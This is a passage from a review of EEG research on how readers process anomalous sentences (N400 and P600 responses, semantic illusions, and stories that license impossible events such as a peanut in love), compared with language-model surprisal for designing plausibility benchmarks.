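In other experiments, conducted in Polish, Szewczyk and Schriefers (2011) found that animacy violations produced N400s of the same size as a different kind of anomaly did. In one of their stories, translated by Naumann and Petersen, a grandmother gets out some wool and knits a scarf, a medicine or an employee. On average 44% of people offered the expected noun, and nobody offered either of the others. Nobody can knit a medicine or an employee, but only "employee" also breaks the requirement that the object of "knit" be lifeless.

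Naumann and Petersen also describe an experiment by Kuperberg and colleagues, in which sentences ended with people cautioning either "the trainees" or "the drawer". Both endings were unexpected and equally related to the context, but "drawer" produced a slightly larger N400. Cautioning trainees makes sense, however, whereas knitting a medicine is already impossible. One explanation is that an animacy violation adds to the N400 when the alternative makes sense, but adds little when the alternative is also impossible.

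False statements raise the N400 as well. Hagoort, Hald and Bastiaansen (2004), in *Integration of word meaning and world knowledge in language comprehension*, relied on Dutch readers knowing that Dutch trains are yellow. HealthDay's *Truth, Lies, and Language Processing* reports that 30 Dutch speakers took part and that the sentences described the trains as yellow, white or sour. The "white" sentence is false but possible, while the "sour" sentence makes no sense because "sour" applies to things one can taste. The researchers concluded from the electrical recordings that readers use word meaning and knowledge of the world rapidly and in parallel. Hagoort told HealthDay that this should settle a debate over whether people must work out what a sentence means before judging whether it is true.

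The result is evidence against the idea that readers always detect a violation of a word's requirements first, but it doesn't show that all possible but untrue sentences produce as large an N400 as senseless ones. Dutch readers would strongly expect "yellow", so part of their response to "white" may come from not seeing the expected word. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues' readers had no comparable fact about who discovers cures, and when they were only reading, an unlikely discoverer did not produce a reliably larger N400 than a doctor did.

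Animacy violations do not always increase the N400. *Category Mistakes Electrified* notes that the sentences in which breakfast eggs would eat produced a P600 instead, so the P600 might seem the safer measure of impossibility.

### Does a P600 mean that a reader has detected an impossible event?

Paczynski and Kuperberg's results suggest that the brain responds differently to animacy violations and to unlikely events, but Vega-Mendoza and colleagues did not find the same pattern. When their readers judged plausibility, "patient" produced the largest positive shift in the P600 window, although a patient could discover a cure. Readers also found this type of sentence the hardest to judge. They took 497 milliseconds on average to call it implausible, against 350 for the inanimate "stamp", and made the most unexpected judgements about it. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues therefore think that the late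 positivity came from deciding whether the sentence was plausible, and the effect disappeared when readers did not have to decide.

However, difficulty doesn't explain everything in their data. At the back of the head, where the P600 is usually strongest, the response to "stamp" was about 2 microvolts more positive than the response to "doctor", even though "stamp" was the easiest anomaly to judge. "Medication" is just as impossible but produced no such effect there, so neither explanation fits all the endings.

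Whether a P600 appears can depend on the task. In a Dutch experiment that Vega-Mendoza and colleagues cite, sentences in which a tree "played" in the park produced an N400 and a P600 when people judged them, but only an N400 when people just read them. Paczynski and Kuperberg mention an experiment from their own group in which animacy violations still produced a P600 during ordinary reading, but a smaller one. A human baseline that uses the P600 therefore depends partly on the task people were given.

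Szewczyk and Schriefers (2008), in *Processing of semantic incongruencies during comprehension of Polish*, reported a P600 for direct objects that broke a verb's animacy requirement. In their 2011 experiment, also with Polish sentences, the P600 was larger for knitting an employee than for knitting medicine. Both events are impossible, so impossibility can't explain the difference. Szewczyk and Schriefers concluded that readers process animacy differently from other kinds of meaning.

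Polish grammar may have contributed, because the endings of masculine nouns and their adjectives depend on animacy, and the P600 is a well-known response to grammatical problems. However, Szewczyk's later doctoral research, summarised in Radboud University's *Thesis defense Jakub Szewczyk (Donder series 230)* (2016), found that readers are sensitive to animacy even when it does not affect the sentence's grammar or who does what.

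Quante, Bölte and Zwitserlood (2018), in *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading*, compared possible and impossible anomalies. They wrote 150 short German stories that led readers to expect a particular noun, and gave each story both the expected ending and an anomalous one. They used raters' judgements of how possible the events were to sort the anomalous endings into 105 impossible and 45 possible ones. In an impossible story, a doctor puts a broken leg in a bird for ten weeks, where readers expect a cast. In a possible one, a woman who needs to save space in her small room buys a pig, where readers expect a loft bed.

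The 32 readers did not judge plausibility and only answered a comprehension question after a quarter of the stories. The N400 was about the same for possible but anomalous endings (−3.01 microvolts) and impossible ones (−2.82), compared with 0.83 for the expected noun. The late positivity at the back of the head was also similar, at 2.95 microvolts for possible endings and 3.16 for impossible ones, compared with 0.98 for the expected noun. This suggests that the positivity is not a response to impossibility, because the pig, a possible ending, also produced it.

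At the front left of the head, the possible anomalies were 0.63 microvolts more positive than the impossible ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068). When Quante and colleagues accounted for the properties of individual words, only word length reliably predicted the size of this response.

The comparison was not strong. Each reader saw at most 17 of the possible but anomalous endings. The possible and impossible endings came from different stories, so they weren't minimal pairs, and the possible ones were rarer, longer words with fewer similarly spelled neighbours. Raters also gave the "possible" endings an average of only 2.0 on a scale where 4 meant possible, against 1.2 for the impossible ones. Readers may have found a pig bought to save space nearly as impossible as a leg in a bird.

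Still, the late positivity appeared without a judgement task, which is hard to explain if it comes only from deciding. One possible reason comes from Paczynski and Kuperberg, who proposed that a P600 is most likely when a strong expectation clashes with an interpretation that makes no sense. On this view, a possible event can produce a P600 if the context makes readers strongly expect something else, and an impossible event can produce one without strong expectations if the task encourages readers to look for problems. In the German stories, 77% of people on average had supplied the expected noun.

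The framework fits most of these results, but its flexibility makes it hard to test. Paczynski and Kuperberg acknowledged that researchers still had to determine how much context and how strong an expectation are needed to produce a P600 for a given degree of implausibility and a given task.

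## Semantic illusions: anomalies that people miss or register late

People don't always notice when a sentence is anomalous. Some of Vega-Mendoza and colleagues' readers, for example, accepted a patient as the discoverer of a cure. People miss other anomalies much more often, and in predictable ways, so anyone who uses human responses as a standard has to decide whether a good model should notice them or miss them too.

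Researchers use the term "semantic illusion" for two findings that are easy to confuse. In the Moses illusion, people answer a question without noticing that it contains an error. In the semantic P600, people judge a sentence to be odd, but the odd word produces a P600 and no larger an N400 than a sensible word would. Brouwer, Fitz and Hoeks (2012), in *Getting real about Semantic Illusions*, trace the term to Erickson and Mattson's 1981 study of the Moses question. Psycholinguists extended it to brain recordings because the absence of a larger N400 suggested that readers were briefly fooled.

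*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term in another sense, for a language model's wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly in at least one other wording. The question need not contain an error, so this usage has little to do with anomalies.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although in the Bible Noah took them. Erickson and Mattson asked four questions of this kind after warning people that some might be unanswerable. According to the review of earlier work in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), people were fooled 52.3% of the time even though they knew the relevant facts. The rate fell to 26.5% when people judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false. The illusion disappeared when Moses was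 replaced with Nixon.

People are most likely to miss a wrong name when it resembles the right one. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulated two decades of such studies, including a Dutch one in which people missed closely related names 29% of the time and less related names 16%. A similar sound also makes the wrong name easier to miss. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay asked for Louis Armstrong's famous line when he first set foot on the moon, and people usually accepted the question despite knowing that he was a jazz musician. People miss the wrong name less often when the sentence draws attention to it. In a French experiment, they accepted 9.2% of false statements when an "It was…" phrase highlighted the wrong name, against 34.1% when it highlighted another word.

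People can miss a flat contradiction in the same way if its words suit the topic. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where to bury the survivors of an air crash, and 60% noticed the problem. Only 23% did when the question said "the surviving dead". Depending on the wording, detection rates were 73% to 93% for a bicycle crash but only 26% to 46% for a plane crash. People associate plane crashes with burials, so the question seems to fit, and "dead" fits even better.

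Reder and Kusbit (1991) found evidence against the idea that people notice the error and politely ignore it. They told some people to take every question literally and others to overlook small inconsistencies. If people noticed errors and then ignored them, overlooking errors should have been harder because it takes an extra step. Instead, the people told to overlook them were faster and more accurate. Studying the relevant facts beforehand sped up people's answers but did not help them catch the wrong name, so poor memory isn't the explanation. Skimming doesn't explain it either, because people read the words more slowly when they missed the error.

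Reder and Cleeremans instead proposed partial matching, in which people compare a question with what they remember and accept it once enough of the parts fit. Moses, a biblical figure, fits well enough with arks and animals, but Nixon does not. Psychologists call such shallow reading "good enough" processing. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* describes it as a heuristic that produces an automatic answer without building a complete representation of the sentence.

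Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether the illusion survives when the correct answer is on the screen. They gave 98 students 40 questions, half of them distorted, with four possible answers: the illusion answer, which people give when they miss the distortion ("two" for the Moses question), a wrong answer ("three"), "can't say" and "don't know". The instructions explained that "can't say" was correct for questions with no answer, but the students still chose the illusion answer for 49% of the distorted questions. Letting people win or lose money in later experiments reduced the illusion only slightly. Some of the students probably chose the illusion answer because they didn't know the facts behind the question, since 120 other people who were asked directly for those facts answered correctly only 69.7% of the time.

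In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz printed the questions in a hard-to-read font. People fell for the Moses question less often, but they also gave fewer correct answers to an undistorted question. They may have become more suspicious of every question rather than better at detecting errors. A benchmark therefore needs the undistorted Noah question as well as the Moses one, because a model that objects to every question would otherwise get full marks.

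### Larger P600, same N400

*Category Mistakes Electrified* describes how Kuperberg and colleagues (2003) changed the sentence "For breakfast the boys would only eat toast and jam" in three ways. One version was unlikely ("the boys would only bury toast and jam"), one violated animacy ("the eggs would only eat toast and jam"), and one was ungrammatical ("the boys would eats"). They expected both the unlikely verb and the animacy violation to produce an N400. "Bury" did, but "eat" after "the eggs" produced a P600, as a grammatical error does.

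Other studies soon found the same pattern. Kolk and colleagues (2003) reported it, and Hoeks and colleagues (2004) found it in Dutch sentences that end with the verb, so that readers see both nouns first. Kim and Osterhout (2005) tested sentences in which a meal was devouring, and van Herten and colleagues (2005) tested sentences in which foxes hunted poachers. Nieuwland and van Berkum (2005) used short stories, including one in which a woman at an airline check-in counter speaks to a suitcase. The table gives the results as Brouwer and colleagues collected them, each compared with a sensible sentence. The Dutch sentences are translated word for word.

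| Sentence up to the critical word | Larger N400? | Larger P600? |
|---|---|---|
| The javelin has the athletes thrown | no | yes |
| The javelin has the athletes summarised | yes | yes |
| The hearty meal was devouring | no | yes |
| The dusty tabletops were devouring | yes | not at first, but yes in a 2009 study |
| The fox that on the poacher hunted | no | yes |
| For breakfast the boys would watch | yes | no |
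| For breakfast the eggs would eat | no | yes |
| For breakfast the eggs would watch | slightly, if at all | yes |
| Next, the woman told the suitcase (after a story about it) | no | yes |

Animacy alone doesn't explain when the N400 stays small. Neither meals nor tabletops can devour anything, but only the sentences about tabletops produced a larger N400. The N400 also did not grow when a fox hunted a poacher, which is unlikely but doesn't violate animacy because both are alive. In nearly every sentence where the N400 stayed small, the words were related in meaning.

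### Why the N400 stays small

Hoeks and colleagues suggested that readers are briefly under the illusion that the sentence makes sense. Van Herten and colleagues developed this idea into a model with two parallel processes. One uses grammar to work out who did what. The other is a quick heuristic that combines the words into the most likely event regardless of grammar, in this case athletes throwing a javelin. The N400 stays small because that event is easy to construct. The slower grammatical analysis then produces the reading that the javelin threw the athletes, and the effort of resolving the conflict between the two readings produces the P600.

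The account explains the javelin and fox sentences well, but it has difficulty with others in the table. No rearrangement of eggs, breakfast and watching gives a likely event, so "the eggs would watch" should have produced a clear N400 and no P600. "The javelin has the athletes summarised" makes no sense in any arrangement, so the two processes should agree, leaving no conflict to cause a P600. Kuperberg proposed that a clash over who can play which role blocks further processing of meaning, which would explain the result for the eggs sentence. But she and her colleagues later found both an N400 and a P600 for a sentence in which a journalist "astonished the article", where the same clash should have blocked the N400. Brouwer and colleagues compared five models with two or more parallel processes, and all five wrongly predicted an N400 for the sentence in which the woman spoke to the suitcase.

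Their own proposal, which involves no illusion, is that the N400 reflects how hard it is to retrieve a word's meaning from memory, while the P600 reflects how hard it is to fit that meaning into the reader's picture of what is happening. "Javelin" and "athletes" both make "thrown" easy to retrieve, whatever the word order or grammar, so the N400 is the same in the sensible sentence and the absurd one. Readers then struggle to picture a javelin throwing athletes, which produces a P600. In the suitcase story, the suitcase has already come up several times, so its meaning is easy to retrieve even though nobody would expect the woman to speak to it. "Summarised" is hard both to retrieve and to fit in, so it produces both responses.

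*Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension* tested this by varying how strongly readers expected a word and whether an earlier clause contained related words. The researchers chose clauses that readers could not mistakenly combine with the target word into a plausible event. The related words still reduced the N400, which is hard to explain as a misreading. A word that broke the verb's selectional restriction produced a P600, although the sentence was grammatical.

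The retrieval account has more trouble explaining anomalies that produce only an N400. If a senseless word is hard to fit into its context, it should usually produce a P600 as well. Delogu et al. (2025) cite a review of experiments on such words, only about a third of which reported an N400 followed by a P600. Brouwer and colleagues expect the P600 to depend strongly on the reader's task, and an N400 can hide a P600 that overlaps it. Both points could explain the missing P600s, but they also make the prediction harder to refute.

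A noisy-channel account instead proposes that a reader who meets an absurd sentence may infer that the writer meant something else, because people constantly deal with typing errors and slips of the tongue. For example, "The hearty meal was devouring" is only a few letters from "The hearty meal was devoured." On this account, the N400 depends on the sentence the reader thinks was intended, and the P600 depends on the size of the correction. Ryskin and colleagues (2021) found an N400 for ordinary semantic violations and both an N400 and a P600 for violations that readers could easily repair.

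*Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) gives a related idea a mathematical form, by splitting a word's surprisal into two parts that add up to the whole:

surprisal = shallow part (N400) + remaining part (P600)

The shallow part is the surprisal under a quick interpretation that may differ from the literal words. The remainder is the extra surprisal from reading the words literally. In an invented example, "devouring" has a surprisal of 14 bits, and "devoured", which the reader takes to be the intended word, has only 3. The N400 would then reflect about 3 bits and the P600 about 11. If the reader could not repair the word, nearly all the surprisal would be in the shallow part, giving a large N400 and little or no P600.

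### Chow and Phillips's test in Mandarin

The misreading and noisy-channel accounts both require a sensible alternative for the reader to find. In *No semantic illusions in the "Semantic P600" phenomenon* (2013), Chow and Phillips removed that alternative. Their first Mandarin experiment separated the effects of role reversal, animacy violation and relatedness in meaning between the words, which earlier sentences had mixed together. Their second used role reversals in which every participant in the event satisfied the animacy requirement.

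Animacy violations with no plausible alternative reading produced the same P600 as role reversals. Anomalous words strongly related to the words before them produced no N400 effect, whether or not they violated an animacy requirement. Chow and Phillips concluded that the sentence's implausible meaning caused the P600, and that the N400 stayed small because the words were closely related and the context did not lead readers to expect anything in particular.

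This is strong evidence against the idea that readers must believe a sensible version of a sentence before a P600 can appear. Readers may still sometimes repair a sentence, as they may have done in Ryskin and colleagues' experiment, and animacy may still affect these responses in some cases. Paczynski and Kuperberg found a large N400 to "medication" when it was presented as the discoverer of a cure, even though the word fit the topic. Their readers saw the noun after a verb that called for a living discoverer, whereas in the role reversals the verb came after both nouns.

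The missing N400 also depends on timing. In her thesis, *The Temporal Dimension of Linguistic Prediction*, Chow found that the N400 does respond to role reversals when readers have more time to predict the verb. This suggests that readers know who the participants are before they can use each one's role to predict the verb. In *Context-Driven Expectations in Real-Time Sentence Processing*, Lee (2025) concludes from experiments with adults and children that people generally represent the roles correctly, and that errors tend to arise later, when people have to fit a new word into the sentence without a strong expectation of what it will be.

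### Matching a human response that is wrong

People rate "the eggs would eat" as odd, but their N400 to "eat" is the same as in a sensible sentence. A model that gave "eat" a low surprisal would match the N400 but contradict the ratings, and a high surprisal would do the reverse. Because the sentence has no single human baseline, benchmark designers have to state which response to compare the model with before running it. If they chose afterwards, they could call almost any result humanlike.

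The Moses question also requires choosing whether to score models on accuracy or on resemblance to people. A model that always notices the wrong name is more accurate than people but does not read like them, so it should score well on a benchmark of factual care but not in a study of how people read. A single wrong answer is weak evidence of resemblance. People often miss the wrong name when it is Moses but not when it is Nixon, and they notice it more often when it is highlighted. A model that also answers "two" for Nixon does not match that pattern.

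### Role reversals in language models

Early results came from small models. In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) tested versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, all released by 2019, on sentences from two sets of brain-potential experiments. They subtracted the verb's surprisal in the plausible sentence from its surprisal in the implausible one, so a positive difference meant that the model gave the verb a lower probability in the implausible sentence. They changed the sentences in three ways.

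- They swapped the participants in 120 pairs, turning "which customer the waitress served" into "which waitress the customer served".
- They replaced a participant in another 120, turning "which illustrator the author had hired" into "which readers the author had hired".
- They changed the verb form in 96, turning "The hearty meal was devoured" into "The hearty meal was devouring".

In people, only replacing a participant affects the N400 immediately. Like people, the models were less sensitive to swapped participants than to replaced ones, and the smallest GPT-2 showed no sensitivity to swaps. But the verb form, which has no effect on the human N400, produced the largest difference in every model. Lee and colleagues infer that the models relied on particular words, while people apply a general notion of roles. Part of the gap may arise because "devoured" and "devouring" are different words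 with different overall frequencies, whereas "served" is the same word in both of its sentences.

Lee and colleagues looked inside the models for the attention head that most strongly linked the verb to its subject. An attention head is a component that determines how much weight the model gives to each other word. In the smallest GPT-2, this head put about half its weight on the correct subject and under a fifth on the object, in both sensible and reversed sentences. So the model apparently tracked who was serving but made little use of that information when predicting the verb.

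That model looks humanlike when compared with the N400, but not when compared with what people write when asked to continue a sentence. *Decomposition of surprisal* notes that GPT-2 tends to underestimate the surprisal of role reversals, even though people's cloze probabilities for the normal and reversed versions differ greatly. Lee and colleagues found that larger models matched people's considered interpretations more closely but their early brain responses less closely.

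Newer models can still rely on plausibility when a sentence is complex or they have to do another task at the same time. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) nested more and more clauses inside sentences to find the point at which models stop following the structure and rely on plausibility instead. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) had models do arithmetic while answering comprehension questions. Several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, then misread implausible sentences as their plausible counterparts. For example, they answered "yes" when asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail, after a sentence in which he had not. Errors were most common when the arithmetic involved 30-digit numbers.

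Some of those errors reflect a general tendency to say "yes", because the models did worse on questions whose correct answer was "no". But that tendency can't explain why the models also often answered "no" when asked whether an implausible sentence had expressed its implausible meaning. The second task made this error more common. Other models in the study did not show the pattern, so misreading during a second task is not a general property of language models. It resembles the good-enough reading that psychologists see in people, but the Moses question can fool people even without a second task.

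### Moses questions and false assumptions

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reports that early or smaller models often answered "two" to the Moses question. The paper suggests that they matched the question to a learned pattern without checking the name, which resembles the partial-matching account of why people miss the error. It uses the example to warn against concluding too much from isolated failures. People who answer "two" still know who built the Ark, so the same mistake in a model is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

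GPT-3 made many such intuitive errors, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them. The Moses question is a poor test of newer models because it is so famous that it appears many times in their training text, along with the explanation of the trick. Less familiar versions are better tests, provided the tester also checks that the model knows the underlying fact.

A model that answers famous trick questions correctly may still miss other false assumptions. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) tested models on false presuppositions, which are assumptions that a sentence makes without stating them. The Moses question, for example, presupposes that Moses took animals on the Ark. The researchers varied the wording that introduced the false assumption, the surrounding construction and the probability of the scenario. Models had trouble rejecting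 the false assumptions, especially when the stakes of misinformation were high.

The closest match to a human illusion comes from Dutch. *When Context Misleads* (2026) studied coherence illusions, in which a short text seems to hang together although it doesn't. For example, the word "again" requires an earlier event of the same kind, but readers may accept it when the context mentions a similar event that doesn't meet this requirement. The study tested ten models, six trained only on Dutch and four multilingual, on the texts from three experiments with people. The models showed the illusion too, and their surprisal at the critical word followed Dutch speakers' reading times and acceptability judgements. Because the experiments had already measured where people go wrong, the study could test whether models made the same errors in the same places, which a single wrong answer to the Moses question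 cannot show.

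## Deciding how much context to give: stories in which a peanut falls in love

"The eggs would eat" is impossible at an ordinary breakfast but would be fine in a cartoon about eggs. Michaelov and colleagues reason that a sentence with an animacy violation describes something impossible when read literally. But in the cartoon the eggs literally eat, so the label "impossible" also assumes that the sentence is about the real world. Anyone building a test has to decide whether to leave that assumption unstated, state it, or replace it with a story in which the event makes sense.

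### The yacht and the peanut

Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006), in *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, tested how far a story can change what counts as an anomaly. On a two-step view of comprehension, people first work out a sentence's meaning from its words alone and only then relate it to the story, so "The girl comforted the clock" should cause difficulty at first in any story. On a one-step view, people use the story straight away, so the right story should prevent the difficulty.

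The first experiment used 60 spoken Dutch stories, each six sentences long and in two versions. In one story, a psychotherapist sees a patient with emotional problems, who is either a sailor or a yacht. Every sentence of the yacht version contains an animacy violation. Each listener heard 30 stories with such violations and 30 without, mixed with 90 ordinary stories, and had no task besides listening. Recordings from seven of the 31 listeners were too noisy to use, which left 24.

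In the first sentence, "yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor" (p = 0.024, partial eta squared about 0.20). Their N400s did not differ significantly in the third and fifth sentences. In the third sentence, the verb before the noun, "consoled", produced a larger N400 in the yacht story than in the sailor story, between 400 and 700 milliseconds after the word (p = 0.044). This effect was gone by the fifth sentence. Nieuwland and Van Berkum suggest that listeners to the third sentence already expected the yacht to be the one consoled, but did not yet fully accept it.

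A missing effect is weak evidence by itself. The effect in the first sentence was modest, so 24 listeners could easily have failed to show a smaller one later. "Yacht" had come up several times by then, and repeating a word shrinks its N400. Listeners might also have stopped paying attention to an absurd story.

The second experiment addressed these objections by looking for an effect in the opposite direction. Its 42 listeners heard 60 stories about objects that behave like people. In one of them, a woman watches a peanut dance and sing about a girl he has just met. The fifth sentence describes the peanut as either "in love" or "salted", and neither description has appeared before. Although real peanuts are often salted and never in love, "salted" produced the larger N400 (p = 0.001, partial eta squared about 0.40), a response that listeners who had tuned out would not have shown.

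### What an English version adds

Boudewyn and colleagues (2019) extended the design to English. Their 24 listeners heard four-sentence stories about either a person, such as an uncle, or an object, such as a pepper. Words that imply a living character were harder to process in stories about objects than in stories about people in the first sentence, but not in the second. By the fourth sentence, "panicked" produced the same N400 whether it described the pepper or the uncle.

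Their results qualify the Dutch ones. The difficulty in the first sentence appeared as a positive shift from the N400 window through the P600 window, rather than as a larger N400. The tests Nieuwland and Van Berkum reported for "yacht" stop at 600 milliseconds, so they can't rule out a similar late response.

The ordinary meaning of "pepper" evidently also made "spicy" fit better, even when the pepper was a character with feelings. "Spicy" still produced a larger N400 than "panicked" in the pepper stories, but the effect was less than half the size of the one in the uncle stories (partial eta squared of about 0.19 against 0.43).

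The third qualification is that "the pepper" at the start of the second and fourth sentences produced a larger N400 than "the uncle" did, and the gap did not shrink as the story went on. Boudewyn and colleagues attribute this to a general preference in English for living subjects, which a few sentences of story can't remove. So a story can make an event acceptable while some of its words remain harder to process than they would be in a story about people.

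### A changed picture of the peanut, or words that go together

Nieuwland and Van Berkum explain their results with a situation model, a listener's mental representation of who is in a story, what they are like and what is happening. They propose that people who hear about a singing, smitten peanut start to represent it as a creature with feelings, so "in love" fits. Consistent with this, nearly all the listeners said afterwards that they had thought of the objects as cartoon characters, and one took "peanut" to be somebody's nickname.

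The rival explanation is word association. "Singing", "girl", "crazy about her" and "cute" are all associated with love, and none of them has much to do with salt. If association alone makes a word easier to retrieve, "in love" would produce a smaller N400 whether or not anyone had worked out that the peanut was the lover. Brouwer and colleagues' account of semantic illusions would predict the same thing, because it ties the N400 to retrieving a word's meaning and the P600 to integrating that meaning.

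On that account, the late positivity in the English stories is the more informative result. It disappeared by the second sentence, which suggests that listeners no longer struggled to attribute a feeling to a pepper. Association can explain why a word is easy to retrieve, but it less easily explains why listeners stop finding an impossible event hard to picture. The evidence is indirect, though, because listeners heard different words in the first and second sentences.

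### Giving the stories to language models

Surprisal often tracks the size of the N400, so researchers have used it to test whether a model trained only on text would also come to prefer a peanut in love. The studies from 2023 and 2024 used models that are now old, and they are mainly useful today for their design.

Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, gave the original 60 stories to six Dutch models. They measured the surprisal of "in love" and "salted" twice, once after the whole story and once after the final sentence's opening words alone ("The peanut was"). This let them separate two results that are easy to confuse:

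- In a reduction, the story shrinks the advantage that "salted" has in the isolated sentence.
- In a reversal, "in love" becomes less surprising than "salted".

All six models showed the reduction, but only two, both Dutch versions of GPT-2, showed the reversal. In the other four, the two words scored about the same. The human experiment tested only for a reversal, because its listeners never heard the final sentence without the story.

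A much simpler method also produced the human pattern. The researchers represented each word as a vector, averaged the vectors of all the preceding words, and measured how far "in love" and "salted" were from that average. With two of the three sets of vectors, "in love" was closer after the full story and "salted" was closer after the final sentence alone. An average doesn't preserve word order or who did what, so it can't represent the peanut as the one in love. The N400 result can therefore arise without a situation model. People may still use one rather than rely on association, because different processes can rank two words the same way.

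Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, translated the Dutch stories into English and tested ten models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. All ten showed the reversal. In one story, a diamond tells a girl that he likes to eat erasers. Without the story, "valuable" was a less surprising description of the diamond than "foolish", but with the story it was more surprising.

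In stories like the one about the yacht, the models' surprisal at the object also fell sharply after its first mention. At the third mention, when the human N400s no longer differed, surprisal was still higher for the object than for the person in all but the largest of the models. Hanna and colleagues point out that a model could get this result by copying, since language models contain components that make earlier words more likely to appear again. They also tested the models on the English stories of Boudewyn and colleagues, where the critical words had not appeared earlier. The gap between object and person shrank in the larger models but did not close.

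To reduce the help available from a story, Hanna and colleagues then gave the models a single clue. They compared three openings:

- O, the test sentence: "The chair spoke and began to"
- I, the same sentence without the clue: "The chair began to"
- A, a sentence about a person: "The woman began to"

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two sets of next-word probabilities are, such as those a model gives after A and after O:

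D(A‖O) = Σ A(w) log [A(w) / O(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next word w. It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. Across 10,000 sentences, adding the one verb moved every model's predictions for the chair closer to its predictions for a person. After an opening in which a kilt commented, one model's most likely continuations included "walk" and "laugh". After one in which a telephone sighed, however, the most likely continuation was still "ring".

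This is better evidence than the peanut stories that models do more than match a word to a topic, because there is hardly any topic to match. But "spoke and began to" suggests a human action whatever the subject. When the researchers moved the clue away from the end ("After it spoke, the chair began to"), the predictions still shifted towards those for a person, but by less. Some models' predictions had been closer to those for a person than to those for an ordinary chair, but after the change none were. Part of the original shift therefore came from the wording next to the prediction. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the models respond to animacy much as people do, and that behaviour alone can't show how they do it.

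Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024), in *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, asked seven chat models, including GPT-4, to state how surprising each story was on a scale from 0 to 30. The stated surprise was at first higher for objects than for people, but it fell as the story went on, as the N400 does. But a stated number is closer to a plausibility rating than to an early brain response. In their example, the sentence continues after the critical adjective, so the number covers the whole sentence and can't be attributed to that word. The study shows that these models' ratings adjust to a story in which a sandwich can worry, but it has little bearing on whether association or a situation model produces the human N400.

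### When a context permits oddity without pointing to a word

A context can also make odd events acceptable in general, without mentioning anything associated with a particular event. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) used such contexts with unlikely events, not animacy violations. After reading that Mary is a surprising person, people read a sentence about her digging a hole with a fork more easily than one about her digging it with a shovel, but only at the end of the sentence.

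The researchers measured surprisal in nine models from the Llama and Qwen families. Calling Mary surprising made "fork" more probable than calling her boring did, but "shovel" stayed more probable than "fork". They explain that a surprising person might dig with many odd things, so the probability spreads over all of them and none becomes more probable than the shovel. When they asked reasoning models, including GPT-5, to rate from 0 to 100 how expected each word was, the models rated "fork" above "shovel" for the surprising Mary.

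The peanut story contains many words that lead to "in love" in particular, and models reverse their preference when given it. Their surprisal does not reverse when Mary is described as surprising, a description that allows for the fork but does not lead to it. This difference would be expected if the reversal in the peanut stories depends heavily on association, although the two sets of materials also differ in other ways. The result of a context test can also depend on whether the tester takes surprisal or a stated judgement as the model's answer.

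### Choosing the context for a test

*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) has a design that a tester can adapt. It uses 100 sets of sentences from a study by Jouravlev and colleagues (2019). The anomaly in this example is physical, but the design would also suit animacy violations.

| Condition | Context sentence | Test sentence, up to the critical word |
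|---|---|---|
| Control | The kids were looking at a canary in the pet store. | The bird had a little beak |
| Neutral context | Anna was definitely a very cute child. | The girl had a little beak |
| Licensing context | The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween. | The girl had a little beak |

A licensing context is one that makes an otherwise anomalous sentence acceptable. Kauf and colleagues compare probabilities in three ways:

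- With no context at all, the bird's beak should be more probable than the girl's.
- The girl's beak should be more probable after the licensing context than with no context.
- The girl's beak should be more probable after the licensing context than after the neutral one.

The last comparison is the most demanding, because any earlier sentence about a girl may make a later one more probable, whatever it says about canaries. Six models with seven billion parameters each passed it for 90% to 99% of items when the researchers scored only the word "beak", but for 76% to 84% when they scored the whole sentence. The models quickly adjusted after the unexpected "beak", and sometimes assigned the rest of the sentence ("and a bright yellow tail") a higher probability in the anomalous version than in the licensed one. Scoring the critical word is therefore a better way to detect an effect of context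 than scoring the whole sentence.

Isolated sentences suit a test of whether a model knows what normally happens. They match the usual rating study only if the tester takes the raters' instructions into account. Paczynski and Kuperberg asked raters how likely each event was in the real world, which excludes cartoons. A model assigns a probability to a sentence without that instruction, and it was trained on fairy tales as well as news. A neutral context that establishes an ordinary setting brings the model's task closer to the raters', and a tester who adds one should give it to the raters as well.

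A licensing context suits a different question, whether a model can set aside what normally happens. The version without the context is essential, because a model that always prefers "in love" to "salted" would otherwise appear to have understood the story. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen's distinction between reducing and reversing a preference also matters when reporting the result. The human N400 reversed, so a model that only reduces its preference for "salted" has not matched it.

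The other items in a test are also context. If listeners can get used to a talking pepper within a sentence, a long list of absurd sentences in one prompt might shift a model's expectations too. Liu and colleagues gave their models one item at a time to avoid such effects. People in rating studies usually see many items in a row and remember their earlier answers, so mixing in plenty of plausible sentences helps keep their standard steady.

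None of these designs fully separates association from an updated picture of the situation. A story could separate them by keeping the romantic words but applying them to someone else. Suppose a woman eats from a bowl of peanuts while singing about a man she has just met and is crazy about. "The peanut was in love" is then as closely related to the story as before, but nothing in the story makes it possible. Averaged word vectors would still favour "in love", whereas a reader who keeps track of who feels what should find it absurd. Such stories would need new human data, and ratings alone would not be enough to match the N400, because people's early responses might follow the association.

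## Building the sentences and collecting human ratings

Most plausibility tests use pairs of single sentences rather than stories. Test writers have to make the two sentences in a pair differ in plausibility and as little else as possible, then check that other people see the intended difference. Mistakes at either stage can make a model look better or worse than it is.
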